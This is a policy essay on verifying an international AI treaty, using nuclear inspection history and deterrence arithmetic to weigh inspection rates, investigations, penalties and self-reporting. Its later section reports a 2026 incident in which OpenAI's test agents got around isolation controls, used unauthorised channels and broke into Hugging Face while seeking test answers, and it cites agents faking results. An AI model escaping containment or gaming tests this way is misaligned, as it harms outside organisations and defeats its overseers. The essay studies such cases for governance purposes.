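The treaty should state the chance that inspectors visit each declared data centre in any month, and use a random draw that both sides can verify to decide whether they go. It should not limit the number of visits per year. In the test ban example, a one-in-five chance of inspection every month deterred all violations, while a quota left the inspected state free to cheat once the visits ran out.

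This clause assumes that the operator can't remove the evidence between the draw and the inspectors' arrival. If the operator could hide half of all violations by stopping the forbidden work in time, the visit rate would have to double to 0.4. Secure logs would reduce the problem, because inspectors could still check last month's work.

The clause also assumes that inspections never lapse. Baker points out that the 1991 START treaty let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. A similar exemption in an AI treaty would suspend inspections just when a government might be most tempted to break out.

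An AI treaty would do better to set the chance of detection than the number of checks, since inspectors need more checks as algorithms improve. The IAEA's history supports this. According to Baker, the agency could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection equipment, by majority vote. Others needed ratification by national legislatures, took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. But members could also use this flexibility to weaken inspections, as the negotiators of the nuclear rules feared.

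Members should also pay for several years of inspections in advance. Gan's model of a pause assumes payment up front, and a real treaty would meet that assumption only if members could not reclaim unspent money. If funding is set in annual budgets, it may not match the amount of work. The Slovenian newspaper article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (Delo) reports that the main American agency for testing AI has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year, and British developers released one.

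### What happens after an alarm

Negotiators should settle the terms of an investigation before anyone has something to hide, as an incident in July 2026 shows. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises.

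OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's own report traced the agents' behaviour to more than two months before the break-in, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* explains. The investigation therefore missed the period in which the behaviour developed. Still, no treaty required OpenAI to admit anyone, so it was more open than it had to be. METR now wants outside experts to have much broader access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

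An AI treaty could specify how far back investigators may look, whether they may run the model, and how soon the inspectee must answer. It should also specify what happens if the inspectee refuses. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a party which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This assumes that innocent parties have no strong reason to refuse, but Iraq had one because Saddam Hussein feared for his safety. A refusal should therefore lead to a more thorough investigation before any penalty.

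The investigation also needs a deadline. When the IAEA reported on 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Such delays may be tolerable when a secret plant takes years to build. But if the other side had only a few months to respond to a violation of an AI pause, it would have to act before the investigation ended or lose its chance. A treaty could address this with a temporary measure that takes effect automatically, such as switching off the disputed chips. The measure would have to harm an innocent party so little that its rivals would gain nothing by raising false alarms.

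### Judging inspectors who find nothing

Members should judge the inspectorate by how well it secures compliance rather than by how many violations it catches. As far as Baker could establish, no state has tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under the IAEA's full safeguards. An agency that needed to catch violations to justify its budget would have to count this record as a failure. But a clean record at declared sites doesn't prove compliance.

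A better measure is whether inspectors can find violations that a friendly team has staged. If deterrence requires a 20 per cent chance of detection, an inspectorate that only just meets that threshold would miss ten staged violations in a row about 11 per cent of the time, and twenty in a row about 1 per cent of the time. Members would need around twenty tests before missing every violation was strong evidence that the inspectorate was below the threshold. The method also assumes that staged violations are as well hidden as real ones, which is probably false because a government could spend years preparing a real one.

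### When the gain is much larger than the penalty

A government that expected AI to give it lasting military superiority might see far more to gain than the 20 in the test ban example. If the gain were 1,000 and the penalty still 80, the deterrence threshold would be 1,000/1,080, or 93 per cent.

The next table applies this to two kinds of inspection. The third column is for a log of 10,000 segments, 200 of them forbidden, where checking a forbidden segment has a 30 per cent chance of recognizing it. The last column is for a hidden data centre that inspectors have a one-in-seven chance of finding each month, with independent searches.

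| Gain from an undetected violation | Chance of detection needed | Log checks needed | Months a hidden project must take for searches to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 38 | 2 |
| 100 | 56% | 135 | 6 |
| 500 | 86% | 329 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 431 | 17 |

The log checks remain manageable, since 431 segments are only about 4 per cent of the total. The hidden site is harder to police, because monthly searches would not deter a government from trying for a gain of 1,000 if it could finish the forbidden work there in a year.

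Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the inspectee has found a disguise that fools every check. Detection can then never exceed 90 per cent, so no number of inspections will reach 93 per cent. Inspections can still deter a government whose gain is at most nine times the penalty, or 720. Lowering the gain below 720 would therefore make deterrence possible, which no increase in the inspection budget could do. The penalty for a detected violation also has to be almost certain. If the inspectee expects to be penalised for only nine in ten detected violations, even perfect detection won't deter it.

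A treaty can change the balance by making compliance more valuable. Suppose each member receives shared benefits from AI worth 300, and a violator loses them even if it is not caught. Relative to compliance, the gain from cheating falls to 700 and the penalty rises to 380, which lowers the threshold to 65 per cent. If an undetected violator kept the benefits, it would be 72 per cent. Doubling the penalty to 160 instead of sharing benefits would lower the threshold only to 86 per cent.

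One such proposal is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. It would combine domestic regulation with broad sharing of AI's benefits, and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. It is difficult to persuade the weaker side that such terms are fair. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

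Another way is to make a short lead less useful, for example by strengthening defences against attacks by a more advanced AI. In Gan's version with two equally capable rivals, an agreement lasts almost twice as long if a decisive lead takes 18 months to build instead of 12. Sharing research methods to keep leads short could have the opposite effect. Gan calculates that halving how fast the follower learns the leader's methods would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, giving the leader more time to respond. It may therefore be safer to share medicines, revenue or access to finished AI systems than the methods for building them.

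### Is AI harder to verify than nuclear weapons?

Baker expresses "qualified optimism" about verifying AI treaties. With enough preparation, the main difficulties should be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. Verification is easier for AI in one respect, because a few companies make the most advanced chips, while uranium and the equipment to process it come from many places.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a more optimistic assessment of large sites. This draft treaty would require members to gather their AI chips in monitored facilities, and it describes verification for large data centres as "likely to be straightforward", since intelligence agencies probably know where they are. For comparison, the IAEA already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But according to Baker, experts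 think the IAEA's safeguards were weak against secret plants partly because the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them. Iraq's nuclear programme showed that this expectation was mistaken.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal technical tools for verification don't exist yet. They think governments could often use physical inspections of data centres instead, if they had the political will. This may be technically right, but inspections require more access, which is what rivals with secrets to protect are most likely to refuse.

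*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. Nuclear monitoring depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks have not produced evidence that experts would all accept as conclusive. Other common objections in Hatz's review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI are that AI is software, that it changes quickly, that it comes mainly from private firms, and that there is no agreement about its dangers.

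Much of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different tasks. Counting chips is a physical measurement, and the optimists make a good case that inspectors could do it about as well as they account for nuclear material. Judging whether a model is dangerous has no real nuclear counterpart, because IAEA inspectors don't have to determine whether plutonium can be used in a bomb. A treaty limited to chips would therefore be easier to verify, but it would lose its value sooner as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

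### Copies, chips and companies

Inspectors can take back stolen plutonium they find, but once someone has copied a finished AI model, nobody can be sure of having destroyed every copy. Hatz notes that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls based on hardware. The important deadline for inspectors may therefore be the end of training. If each monthly search has a one-in-seven chance of finding a secret training run, three searches give a 37 per cent chance of discovering a three-month run before it ends. Discovery in the fourth month could not restore the earlier situation, but it could still lead to a penalty, and inspectors might find the many chips needed to run the model on a large scale.

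The chips have both permitted and forbidden uses. Baker counts this as a similarity to uranium, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. But turning nuclear material into weapon parts takes between a week and a year, whereas a data centre can switch to a forbidden use just by running a different program. Uranium centrifuges also scatter particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and AI training has no known equivalent. Inspectors of a declared data centre would therefore depend heavily on records and sensors, which the inspected party has a strong incentive to tamper with. Hickey, whom Hatz also reviews, draws on the INF Treaty to recommend designing permitted and restricted systems so that inspectors can tell them apart.

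The inspection games also treat the inspected party as a single decision-maker. Under an AI treaty, a government would make the promise, but private companies would run most of the sites. Suppose a country would lose 80 if inspectors caught one of its companies, but its law would impose a loss of only 20 on the company. If the company would gain 20 from an undetected violation, inspections would deter it only if they had more than a 50 per cent chance of catching it, so inspections just sufficient to deter the government would not deter the company. The treaty therefore has to require each member to punish its own companies, and it relies on governments doing so even when a violation has made a company more competitive.

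Companies can also obstruct a treaty before it is agreed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Nuclear negotiators handled a similar problem better. When states without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, states with nuclear weapons volunteered to open their own commercial plants to the IAEA. The countries that lead in AI could make a similar offer.

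Neither the US nor the Chinese government is currently well prepared to check its own AI companies. The voluntary White House accord leaves the US government dependent on developers' assurances, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The Chinese government has more legal power, but Delo reports that several agencies share it and that many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to companies' models.

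### More than two governments

Each country in a two-country treaty has to watch only one rival, but if ten countries join and each is 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is only 60 per cent. A single violator could end the pause for everyone, and a country outside the treaty could continue without breaking any promise. The deterrence threshold may still work for each member, but it doesn't show whether the agreement as a whole is worth keeping.

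Many countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but under unusual conditions. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz summarizes them, think the treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They doubt a similar AI treaty is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would look like.

Governments disagree about whether winning the race to superintelligence would benefit them, as well as by how much. After 1945, nobody doubted that an atomic bomb would work. President Trump calls superintelligence "almost completely good", while Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA. A leader who shares Trump's view might expect to gain a lot from a breakout and lose little if the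 treaty collapsed. One who shares Wang's fear might expect to lose even from a successful breakout, and would then comply without inspections. Inspections designed for the fearful leader would fail against the confident one, and an election could replace one with the other.

### Violations that nobody ordered

Deterrence assumes that someone decides to break the rule. The Hugging Face incident began during OpenAI's internal tests of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels and reached other organizations' systems. They were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a test, and OpenAI said they had no malicious intent, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. METR has documented 44 incidents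 in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. No AI treaty exists, but if one confined training or testing to approved systems, similar behaviour could break it without any person deciding to.

An AI agent that gets around a control doesn't fit an inspection game, because nobody at the company chose the violation. It doesn't fit ordinary quality control either, because its behaviour may adapt to the inspectors' checks. A penalty on the government can't deter the agent and can only encourage the government and its companies to be more careful.

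Suppose a careless developer has a 5 per cent chance each month of an accidental violation, and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. With a penalty of 80 and a 20 per cent chance of detection, being careful reduces the expected penalty by 0.04 × 0.2 × 80, or 0.64 a month. If the precautions cost 2 a month, the penalty isn't enough to make them worthwhile, even though the same inspections would deter deliberate cheating in the test ban example. The chance of detection would have to be at least 62.5 per cent for the precautions to cover their cost. A treaty would probably do better to require particular precautions and inspect those directly.

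Precautions could make accidental violations less likely. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But even the careful developer in the example would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one accidental violation in any given year, so it would be unrealistic to design a treaty on the assumption that none will occur.

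Accidents also make a true alarm harder to interpret. If a careful developer violates the treaty by accident in 1 per cent of months and deliberately in 0.1 per cent, ten out of eleven violations are accidents. In Gan's game, if inspectors found accidental violations at a rate of 1 per cent a month, there would be a 30 per cent chance of the race restarting during a 36-month pause. In Gan's main example, a false-finding rate of 0.5 per cent a month was enough to prevent an agreement, and true findings of accidents would have the same effect if governments responded to them in the same way.

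A treaty could therefore set a lower penalty for accidents that the inspectee reports itself. An inspectee that hides an accident has a 20 per cent chance of losing 80, so it will report one only if the penalty for reporting is below 16. But deliberate violators may claim that their violations were accidents. If inspectors believed half of these claims and cut the penalty to 16 in those cases, the average penalty for a detected violation would fall to 48 and the deterrence threshold would rise from 20 to 29 per cent. For this reason, the lower penalty should apply only to accidents reported before inspectors begin asking questions, and the inspectee should have to give up anything it gained.

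Self-reporting also works only if the inspectee knows what its systems have done. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A useful clause would therefore require developers to monitor their own agents, keep the records and report serious incidents to their government. No US federal law requires such reports, according to Delo, although some states have passed laws that do.

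Washington and Beijing could send each other these reports through the incident channel they agreed to in September. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement, and classes it as a confidence-building measure that might prevent accidental escalation. After an unintended violation, a prompt warning could be more useful than a penalty. But the government receiving the warning would still need access to the logs to check that the violation was an accident.
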